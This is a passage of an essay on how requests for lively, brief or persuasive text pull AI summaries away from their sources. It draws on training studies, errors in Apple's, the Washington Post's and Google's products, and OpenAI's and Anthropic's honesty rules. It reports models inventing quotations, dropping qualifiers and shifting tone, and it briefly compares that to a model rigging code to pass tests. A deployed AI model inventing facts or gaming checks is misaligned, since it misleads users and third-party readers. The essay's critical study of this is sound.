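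Selecting summaries for faithfulness seems to do little harm to style, on the one indirect measure available. A system could become more faithful by copying its source, but the summaries that Ri and colleagues selected copied slightly less than single drafts did. About 95% of their four-word sequences were absent from the articles, compared with 93% for single drafts. That rules out copying as the explanation for the gain in faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the summaries were pleasant to read. Selecting for faithfulness alone could well favor the dullest draft. A better rule for a style request might be to discard the drafts that fail the check and then choose the liveliest of the rest.

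### Training for both goals

Training can build faithfulness into the model, so it doesn't need nine drafts every time. But an early experiment found that training for faithfulness can conflict with training to follow instructions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and summarize from supplied texts, then trained it further on general instructions, such as requests for creative writing. Its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer answers lost more faithfulness, but short ones also lost a lot, so length did not fully explain the drop.

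Conversely, when the researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, only on tasks with a source text, it became more faithful but worse at following instructions. Mixing those tasks with instruction-following data recovered most of the loss. Their own method, ReSet, improved on this by generating several responses to each training example, scoring them for faithfulness or instruction following, and training the model on the best ones.

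| Version of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Trained on source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Trained on a mixture | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then ReSet (8,000 examples) | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then ReSet (2,000 better examples) | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The last version more than doubled the original model's faithfulness score while lowering its instruction-following score by only 0.02. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers used SummaC both to select the training examples and to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned habits that raise SummaC scores, such as copying sentences. They also measured the two goals on separate tasks, so a model could score well on both by writing lively answers to open questions and plain, faithful summaries, without producing a summary that is both lively and faithful.

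*RePro* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to rewrite web pages as better training data for other models. Each rewrite received one reward for quality and three for faithfulness to the original's meaning, structure and length. All four scores improved under this training, but when the faithfulness rewards were removed, quality quickly reached a high value while the other scores fell sharply. This fits the explanation that training for appeal reduces faithfulness when no part of the reward depends on the source. However, quality as training data is different from appeal to readers, and a rewrite can keep a page's general meaning while dropping a qualifier such as "may".

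Another approach is preference training, which trains a model to make the better of two outputs more likely. When Ri and colleagues trained Llama on its own higher- and lower-scoring drafts, faithfulness rose to 0.724, a larger improvement than choosing among drafts had produced. The model copied no more than before.

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) created the worse output by planting errors in good summaries. The faithfulness score of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 0.72 to 0.77. An LLM judge rated its fluency almost the same (3.92 before and 3.91 after) and its coherence slightly lower (3.60 before and 3.56 after). The faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, but by this measure it had little room to improve.

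The effect depended on the kind of planted error. Swapping only names and other entities did not help the smallest model. Also adding a little unsupported material worked best, and adding more was less effective. Lakara and colleagues warn that if the faulty summary also differs in style from the good one, the model may learn to prefer the good summary's style rather than its faithfulness. A developer who paired dull, accurate summaries with lively, inaccurate ones could therefore train a model to write dull summaries. Pairing two equally lively summaries, only one of them faithful, would avoid this.

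A method already exists for training models to follow requests for brevity. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) trained three open models to write a more complete, more concise or balanced summary on request. The training rewards a higher ratio of completeness to conciseness for the first request, a lower ratio for the second, and a ratio near 1 for the third. The paper reports that the summaries followed these requests and remained faithful, although faithfulness was not rewarded. The concise summaries still omit information, and a completeness score that weights every key fact equally won't make the model more likely to keep a warning than any other key fact. A developer could give warnings extra weight so that the model learns to cut other facts first.

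## Products in use and their readers

Researchers can vary the style a prompt asks for, but the maker of a product often fixes it in advance. A phone alert has to be short, and a podcast with hosts has to sound like people talking. Apple and *The Washington Post* both released AI products of this kind that misreported the news. These cases show that such errors reach the public, though not that the style caused them.

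### Apple's news alerts

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts from one app into a few words. NBC Connecticut reported that in December 2024 the feature combined 22 BBC news alerts into a three-part headline that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to the technology site T3, the original BBC headline began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court".

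The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a similar error, which the journalist Ken Schwencke had spotted. A *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had become "Netanyahu arrested".

Both alerts kept the most striking words and dropped a word that limited them ("suspect" in one, "warrant" in the other). Extreme brevity could well cause this, because a headline has few words to spare. Short summaries seemed no less faithful in the laboratory experiment, but its 50-word allowance left room for limiting words like these.

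The BBC complained to Apple, and the advocacy group Reporters Without Borders called for changes, according to Silicon Republic. In January 2025, Apple withdrew the summaries for news apps and put those for other apps in italics.

They returned that July in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could choose whether to turn them on, and that each summary carried a label naming Apple Intelligence, the company's AI system. Users who turned them on saw a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

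Apple said it had improved the summaries but would not give Ars Technica details, according to *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer*. The German site heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described the new results as ranging from funny to confusing. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the feature stayed in iOS 26.

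### *The Washington Post*'s podcasts

In December 2025, the *Post* added Your Personal Podcast to its app. Listeners choose the topics, the length and the AI hosts, and the system turns the paper's journalism into an episode.

Staff at the *Washington Post* found errors in the paper's AI-generated podcasts within days. In *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, Tani (2025) reported that the paper's head of standards had called the errors "frustrating". Some were only mispronunciations, but according to Michigan Public's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025), the podcasts also invented quotations, attributed real ones to the wrong people, and presented a source's opinion as the paper's position. One employee, quoted in TheWrap's *Washington Post Staffers Decry New AI Podcast Push*, accused the paper of choosing to "deliberately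 warp its own journalism".

Before the launch, more than two-thirds of the scripts failed the *Post*'s internal test of whether they met its standards, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025). Particle.news' *Washington Post Rolls Out AI ‘Personal Podcast’ Despite High Internal Error Rates*, which summarizes that reporting, gives failure rates of 68% to 84% over three rounds of testing. In mid-December 2025, the *Post* still offered the podcast as a beta, with a note in the app advising listeners to "verify information" against the source material.

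A conversational format might encourage errors like the added commentary, because hosts are expected to react to the news and a news article contains no reactions for them to use. Listeners also can't see quotation marks, so if a script leaves out "she said", a source's opinion can sound like the host's or the paper's. The invented quotations are harder to explain this way, because news articles usually contain real ones.

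### A plainer product

Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above many search results, provide a baseline from a format that doesn't need to be lively. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

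| Relation to the cited pages | Share of 98,020 claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6 |
| Supported only in broader terms | 4.4 |
| Not addressed by any cited page | 7.0 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7 |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4 |

Xu and colleagues counted the claims in the last three rows as unsupported. These made up 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. About 58% of the overviews they could check contained at least one unsupported claim.

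The comparison seems reliable, since two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. Grok's access to sources is a larger uncertainty, because Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media posts or videos, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so some correct forecasts counted as errors.

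A stricter definition that counted the whole second row of the table as unsupported would raise the figure to 15.4%. In one example from that row, an overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars that its source had listed for the 2025 ceremony.

The measure also doesn't cover omissions. Health overviews scored highest of any topic, with 94.8% of claims supported. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit in which the vast majority of overviews about baby care and pregnancy lacked basic medical safeguards. The two studies used different searches and measured different things, so their results don't conflict.

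### Why these reports can't isolate the effect of style

It would be a mistake to compare the 11% for AI Overviews with the 68% to 84% for podcast scripts and conclude that the conversational style caused the difference. One figure counts claims and the other counts whole scripts. Suppose a script makes 30 claims, each with the same independent chance e of being wrong, and testers reject it for any error. Then

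share of scripts rejected = 1 − (1 − e)^30

An error rate of about 4% to 6% per claim, lower than the rate for AI Overviews, would be enough to produce a rejection rate of 68% to 84%. The real error rate could be higher if testers overlooked small errors, or lower if they rejected accurate scripts for other reasons.

The Apple cases provide no rate at all. The number of errors that become news depends on three things:

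publicized errors = summaries shown × error rate × chance that someone notices and publicizes an error

If iPhones showed 100 million news summaries in a day, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 100 false alerts. A few famous mistakes could therefore occur with either a very low error rate or a high one.

Even a reliable error rate would not show what caused the errors. Willison understood that Apple's summaries came from a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, running on the phone. The feature also had to merge unrelated stories, which might cause confusion whatever the length of the summary. The podcast system turned articles into scripts and scripts into speech, and the invented quotations could have several causes besides the format. AI Overviews combine several web pages to answer a question, which is a different task from retelling an article.

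Both companies could run the missing comparison. Apple could give the same model the same alerts but let it write two full sentences, and also test it on one alert at a time. The *Post* could have its model write a plain bulletin from the same articles, as long as the podcast, and ask editors to check both without telling them which was which.

### Readers who already know what happened

The people who caught these errors already knew the stories, unlike most people who see a news alert. The BBC knew what it had published, and the *Post*'s journalists knew their own paper's reporting. NBC Connecticut notes that errors in Apple's other summaries were mostly "funny and obvious", perhaps because people know their own group chats.

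A summary may mislead even readers who already know the events. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (September 2026) found that misleading summaries impaired the memory of people who had seen the event. They also found errors in all 20 of the AI summaries of a video that they examined, although the prompts asked for factual, neutral text. As with the podcast scripts, an error in every summary doesn't mean that most of the claims were wrong.

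Other psychologists have found a similar effect with police reports. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested the effect of an AI-generated report 24 hours later (*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, 2026). The same team concludes in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in such a report can distort both memory and perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

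Any system that relies on a knowledgeable person to approve a summary may miss errors. An officer, a doctor or a meeting's chair may check the text against memory instead of a recording or notes. If reading the summary changes what that person remembers, an error in it can start to look correct.

### Reviews that became more favorable

A summary can also mislead by changing the tone of its source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing had changed if the two labels differed:

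framing change = (summaries whose label differs from the source's) / (all summaries)

The average was 26.42%. It was about 22% for the reviews and 30% for the interviews.

Some of these changes may be labeling errors. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of pairs would have at least one wrong label (1 − 0.92²), and most of those pairs would seem to show a change. That is close to the rates of change for reviews in three of the six models. The actual share of false changes is probably lower, because a judge that misreads a review may misread its summary in the same way.

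The summaries did not generally make reviews more positive. An early version of the paper by Alessa and colleagues gives the direction of each change for four of the models. The totals for the Amazon reviews are as follows.

| Model | Became less favorable (%) | Became more favorable (%) | Became positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
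| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.8 | 10.7 | 3.8 |

The last column is a subset of the previous column and covers neutral or negative reviews whose summaries were positive. For every model, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary.

The experiment on buying used only examples like those in the last column. Alessa and colleagues showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers had chosen neutral or negative reviews that a model had turned positive. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

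The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, which is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%. In relative terms, the summaries made people about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

The abstract also doesn't mention that the researchers had selected the summaries for this change. Fewer than one in 25 of the four models' review summaries, on average, turned positive in this way. If only those summaries affected buying, the average effect across all summaries would be about

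0.04 × 31 = 1.2 percentage points

Summaries that toned down praise could reduce or reverse even that effect. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted summary can strongly affect a reader's choice, but not that AI summaries generally increase sales. Participants also only said what they would do, without spending their own money.

The first sentence of UC San Diego's own announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, applies the 32% to customers and chatbot summaries in general, though the announcement later explains how the researchers chose the examples. Live Science then reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure came from questions about news events. Someone who read only the Live Science article would have had no obvious reason to doubt the claim.

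The models were not asked for a favorable tone, so these results, too, concern plain summaries. A reviewer objected that the paper did not compare the models with human summarizers, who also change the tone of what they summarize. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not tell whether models were worse than people.

### What catching an error requires

To catch an error, a reader has to suspect the text, open the source, and notice the difference. If one reader in five opened the source and half of those noticed the error, nine readers in ten would still be misled.

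Readers can't rely on suspicion to detect false claims. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people's sense that they had been lied to had little relation to how many claims were inaccurate. An earlier experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), randomly assigned people to research products with either a language model or a traditional search engine. People using the model worked faster and were more satisfied. They chose about as well as the search group when the model's information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

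AI summaries also make people less likely to open the source. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, reports a field experiment with more than 1,000 users in which AI summaries in search reduced clicks to websites by about 40%. Many of those users may have found all they needed in the summary, but without opening the page they could not have noticed if the summary contradicted it.

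A visible source helps only if people use it. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who had the relevant facts in front of them still followed a model's wrong predictions more often when the model explained them. A citation also doesn't help with an omission unless the reader looks through the source for something the summary doesn't mention.

Warnings such as Apple's leave readers to check summaries themselves, whether or not makers have a duty to provide the warnings. But checking a summary of 22 alerts could mean reading all 22, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, and a podcast listener can't check a quotation while driving. The 2023 shopping experiment suggests that more specific warnings could help by telling people how uncertain an answer is, so that they know when to check.

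Willison concluded from the Apple errors that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. The best reviewer is someone who has the source open and checks the summary before it is sent. A news publisher could do this by writing or approving the short version of its own alert. Human review would be much harder for podcasts made separately for each listener, because no editor could check every episode.

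## Whether a model should flag or resist the trade

Someone who checks a summary before publishing it can correct only the errors they notice. A model could make checking easier by keeping to the source, or by telling the user when a request conflicts with it.

The difficult cases arise when a user asks for a style that the model could achieve better by bending the facts, and the user hasn't said that this is acceptable. Suppose a charity worker pastes a food bank's annual report into a chatbot and asks for a moving fundraising letter. The report contains figures but no stories. The model could make the letter more moving by inventing an opening about a hungry child, and the worker may never have thought about whether that would be all right.

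### Four policies

A developer could train a model to follow any of four policies in such cases:

- *Style first.* Write the most engaging, brief or persuasive version, even if the facts bend.
- *Facts first.* Keep every claim within the source, and go only as far in style as that allows.
- *Facts first, with a note.* Do the same, and tell the user which part of the request the source couldn't support.
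- *Ask first.* Find out what the user wants before writing anything.

Putting style first respects the user's judgment. The charity worker has the report and will decide what to send. An invented child might even be useful in a draft, because it shows where a real story should go. But the worker can only take responsibility for an invention they know about. A made-up child looks just like one from page 14 of the report, and a worker who wanted help because they were short of time may not reread that page. The benefit of inventing one may also be small, since the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave no sign that false claims work better than true ones.

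Under facts first, the model changes only the letter's style, because that is all the worker asked for. This is often enough, but when it isn't, the worker gets a restrained letter without knowing why. They may decide that the model writes badly, or ask again for "much more emotion", when one true story from a colleague would have solved the problem.

A note of a sentence or two would tell the worker this while they can still act on it. It helps only if the model notices the problem and the worker reads the note, and neither is certain.

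Asking the user before writing makes sense when the user has information the model needs, such as a real story or a description of the audience. For most requests, asking slows people down to get an answer the model could have guessed. The user's permission alone is also not a good enough reason to exaggerate findings, because other people will read the result.

A model that puts facts first has to refuse when no faithful version exists in the requested style. If a company supplies only a product's specifications and asks for a testimonial from a delighted customer, the model should decline because it has no customer to quote. It can still write an advertisement in the company's own voice.

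### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish the rules they use in training and acknowledge that their models don't always follow them. OpenAI (2025) set out its rules in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec and has revised them since. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models.

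The two companies mostly agree on implied permission. OpenAI lets context override some defaults, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted swearing. But only an explicit instruction can override the rule against misleading people, which covers third parties as well as the user, and deliberate omissions as well as false statements. A request for an engaging text therefore permits more color, but not an invented child. Context can also override the default against hyperbole, but a word like "breakthrough" can be both hyperbole and a false claim about the evidence. In that case the honesty rule should take precedence, because it is harder to override.

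Askell and colleagues reach a similar result by defining deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone hasn't agreed to "and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". They also say that a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so a model that changes it has read the request too liberally. The grammar correction that reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars would clearly fail this test.

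Both companies allow one-sided writing. When a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, OpenAI's sample answer makes the case without a disclaimer. Askell and colleagues don't count such writing as lying, because their honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which the model claims in its own voice that something is true. A persuasive essay is a performative assertion, which the user and the model both know doesn't directly express the model's views. The model can add a caveat saying so, but it doesn't have to.

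The exemption for performative assertions fits opinions better than facts. The charity worker knows that a fundraising letter doesn't express the model's own view of food banks, but doesn't know that the model made up the child in it. An assertion is performative only if both sides know it is, so the exemption doesn't seem to cover details the model invents without saying so.

The published rules also give some support to notes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. Giving the kilometers without comment counts as misleading the user. Askell and colleagues object to a model that delivers a watered-down version of a task without saying so, and facts first can fairly be described that way when it makes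 a letter noticeably duller. They also say that a model asked to change code so that its tests don't fail should tell the user if it can't find a real solution, rather than rig the code to pass. A model that invents a child to make a letter moving is doing much the same thing as one that rigs the code.

But both companies warn against too many caveats. OpenAI considers it condescending to tell someone who loves the state of Massachusetts that it is technically a commonwealth. Askell and colleagues say unnecessary disclaimers and excessive questions make a model annoying and less useful.

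One of OpenAI's examples is looser than its rules. A user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI rejects a bare announcement because it only repeats what the user provided. It approves a reply with three drafts, one of which advertises cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes. The user never said the bakery sells cronuts. The draft is fairly safe because the reply offers it as a way to highlight a few of the bakery's best pastries, and a baker will notice a pastry they don't sell, but someone rewriting another person's research can't spot an invented detail so easily.

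### What the rules leave open

These rules don't settle who is making the claims in a rewrite. A plain summary looks like a sincere assertion by the model about what the source says. A fundraising letter goes out under the charity's name, so the charity is making the claims. With a news rewrite, the model in effect assures the user that the rewrite is a fair version of the source, and the user then makes the claims to readers. If the rewrite isn't fair, the user may mislead them without knowing it.

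It is also unclear what a model should do when the source itself is wrong. OpenAI wants factual claims to be correct, but it also wants a model that transforms a text to leave alone whatever the user didn't ask to change. The student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher, so a rewrite can't follow both rules without a note. An example about code suggests an answer. A user in a chat asks only for type labels, which mark what kind of data the code handles, on a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search at zero, so it returns zero even when every number is positive. The model should add the labels, leave the bug, and point it out. By analogy, it should keep the student's mistake in the rewrite and mention it separately.

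The analogy is limited because OpenAI's examples of transformations are translation, annotation and formatting, which leave less room for interpretation than "make it livelier" does. A lively rewrite may change nearly every word of a text, so a model can't use a rule against unrequested changes to work out which changes of wording also change a claim.

Most of the honesty rules concern deliberate deception, and a model that turns "may improve" into "improves" out of habit isn't trying to mislead anyone. Askell and colleagues also ask for calibrated confidence, but they mean confidence in the model's own beliefs. A model could be quite sure that cherry juice helps people sleep and still overstate what one study found. A rule for rewriting would need to preserve the source's level of certainty, whatever the model believes.

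Readers outside the conversation have less protection under Anthropic's honesty rules than under OpenAI's. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues focus those rules on people the model interacts with, and donors only read the letter it drafted. The constitution protects donors through its guidance on avoiding harm, under which models should not produce deceptive essays or summaries. That guidance also sets a higher standard for what a model does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. If the worker asked only for a moving letter, the model arguably invented the child on its own initiative.

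### What a user can accept, and for whom

A user who asks for fiction is asking for invention, so a short story based on the cherry juice study can include an invented character like Margaret. Satire is similar. When a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, OpenAI's sample answer supplies one, on the grounds that the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The same is true of readers who can tell that the article is satire. But readers can't always tell, and the models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested couldn't always tell either.

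Someone who asks for an advertisement accepts selective praise and claims too vague to check, such as "the best pie in town", but not a made-up statistic, which could get them into legal trouble. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy on deception, an advertisement can be deceptive because of what it says or leaves out, if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice. The policy allows obvious exaggeration because consumers don't take it literally.

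Journalism has a stricter standard. Under the code of ethics of the US-based Society of Professional Journalists, journalists should take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify a story when they promote or summarize it. The studies of health news found that reporters often fall short of this, but a user who asks for newspaper style can still reasonably expect the profession's standards as well as its phrasing.

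A model has the least room to trade accuracy for style when it is asked to make a medical leaflet "more engaging". A nurse who asks for this probably wants patients to read to the end, and will accept short sentences, a friendly tone and questions as headings. Dropping the side effects would make the leaflet more pleasant but defeat its purpose. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a model can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it isn't vouching for the practice. They add that it should be more careful with alternative medicine, where a misunderstanding could cause harm.

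Even if the nurse approved the cut, the patients would not have agreed to it. Readers see the leaflet, the letter or the alert but not the request behind it, so they can judge how literally to take the text only from its genre. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a personal code that permits a falsehood for a joke only if it is harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes. A donor who reads about an invented child may never learn the truth, so that falsehood might not meet the code's second condition.

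An explicit instruction doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI allows a user to override the rule against misleading people, even though the rule also protects third parties, and warns that using the output to mislead others may violate its usage policies. That makes the user responsible, but the people misled still haven't consented. Askell and colleagues would have the model weigh how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. This takes better account of the donors but makes the model's behavior harder to predict. A simpler solution is to keep the imaginary child in the letter and tell donors there that the child is imaginary.

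### What notes cost

Notes take time to read, and if a model adds one to every rewrite, people will learn to skip them. OpenAI raises this concern about agents, models that act on a user's behalf. If agents ask users to confirm trivial actions, users could get into the habit of approving everything.

False alarms make the habit worse. Let p be the share of rewrites that contain a change that matters, s the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of all other rewrites that it flags by mistake. Then

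share of notes that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10 rewrites in 100 contain a change that matters. The model flags 6 of them, along with 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 6 of its 15 flags (40%) are correct, so users have some reason to ignore them. The model doesn't flag the other 4 important changes, and a user who assumes an unflagged rewrite is accurate will miss them.

Even unreliable notes can be worth reading if the stakes are high. If q is the chance that a note is correct, r the chance that the user fixes the problem because of it, H the harm the change would otherwise do, and c the cost of reading the note, then the note is worthwhile when

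q × r × H > c

With q = 0.4 and r = 0.5, a note is justified only if the harm is more than five times the effort of reading it. A summary read once and thrown away may not meet that threshold. A fundraising letter to 5,000 people easily could, because only one person has to read the note. The case for notes is therefore stronger when the text is meant for other people.

Some notes also don't require a model to catch its own mistakes. If a user asks for personal stories in a summary of an annual report that has none, the model can see this before it writes, leave the stories out, and explain why in a note. Noticing that it has changed "may" to "is" is much harder. An instruction to match the source's certainty, or a separate checker, is a better remedy for that kind of error, though neither is fully reliable.

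This favors specific notes about gaps over general warnings. The user can act on "The report has no patient stories, so I didn't include one." "Some details may have changed, please verify" has the same weakness as Apple's red warning, because the user would have to check everything.

### Evidence on disclosure

The rewriting experiments scored only the rewritten text, so they can't show how often models would tell users about a change without being asked. Belem and colleagues asked for a single sentence, which left a model no room to mention one.

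Researchers already have the tools to test this directly. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models, and used language models to judge whether they followed the rules. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. Researchers could use the same approach to test style requests specifically, since they wouldn't learn much about those from an overall score for following the rules.

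One experiment could ask a model to write a magazine feature based on a report that mentions no people, and record whether the model invents a person, leaves one out without telling the user, or leaves one out and adds a note saying so. Half the prompts should instead use a report that includes a suitable person, to show how often models add unnecessary notes. A second experiment could give users drafts with and without notes and count how many errors they fix before sending.

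OpenAI's product updates give limited evidence of how users respond. In March 2026, the company described fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement to one of its models and said the update reflected user feedback, according to its release notes. Two weeks later, it cut back on closing phrases such as "If you want…", a natural way to begin a note offering to add a real story. People who dislike needless caveats may still want to know that the child in their letter doesn't exist, but developers who respond to complaints about caveats could easily remove useful notes along with the useless ones.

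### Three requests

The best policy depends on who will read the text and whether the user can supply what is missing. The table applies the four policies to three requests. The letter is based on a report that a food bank fed 1,900 families last winter, up from 1,500 the winter before, and that a week's food for a family costs about $30. The news item is based on the cherry juice passage. The alert is based on a story in which police arrested a man on suspicion of starting a fire at Dalton Mill but have not charged him. Italics mark wording the source does not support.

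| Policy | Fundraising letter | Science news item | Two-line alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style first | *Six-year-old Maya went to bed hungry again last night.* | Scientists *have discovered* that tart cherry juice *adds* 20 minutes of sleep. | *Arsonist* caught after Dalton Mill fire |
| Facts first | Last winter, we fed 1,900 families, 400 more than the winter before. About $30 feeds a family for a week. | Older adults with mild insomnia who chose to drink tart cherry juice reported about 20 minutes more sleep a night, but the study can't show that the juice was the reason. | Man arrested over Dalton Mill fire; no charge so far |
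| Note to the user | The report has no personal stories. If you have a real one and permission to use it, it could open the letter. | None needed | Nowhere to put it |
| Question to the user | Do you have a real family's story I can use? | Should I keep the caveats? | Nobody to ask |

For the letter, the best choice is facts first with a note. The worker may well have a story, but the model doesn't need to wait for it, because a note can request the same information as a question while the draft gives the worker something to use in the meantime. The draft can also be more moving than the version in the table. For example, "Imagine opening the cupboard on a Thursday and finding nothing for dinner" is vivid but claims nothing about any particular family. If a model chooses only between invented facts and dry figures, style and faithfulness will seem to conflict more often than they do.

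The model doesn't need to add a note or ask a question when it writes the news item, because a news story can open with the finding and follow with the caveat, as many good ones do. If the format calls for a quotation, the model can take one from the paper and attribute it to the researchers. Asking the user whether to keep the caveats would suggest that dropping them is a matter of taste. If the user later asks for something punchier, the model can usefully add a note explaining that "discovered" would overstate the study.

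The model writing the alert usually has no conversation in which to raise a problem, because an app sends it a story and displays whatever comes back. OpenAI tells models in this position to follow the instructions without comment, since a stray remark could appear on a reader's phone. So the app's developer has to decide in advance and tell the model which words it must never drop, such as "suspected" or "not charged", and which details to cut first. The developer can also let the model refuse by reporting that no faithful version fits, in which case the app shows the publisher's own headline.
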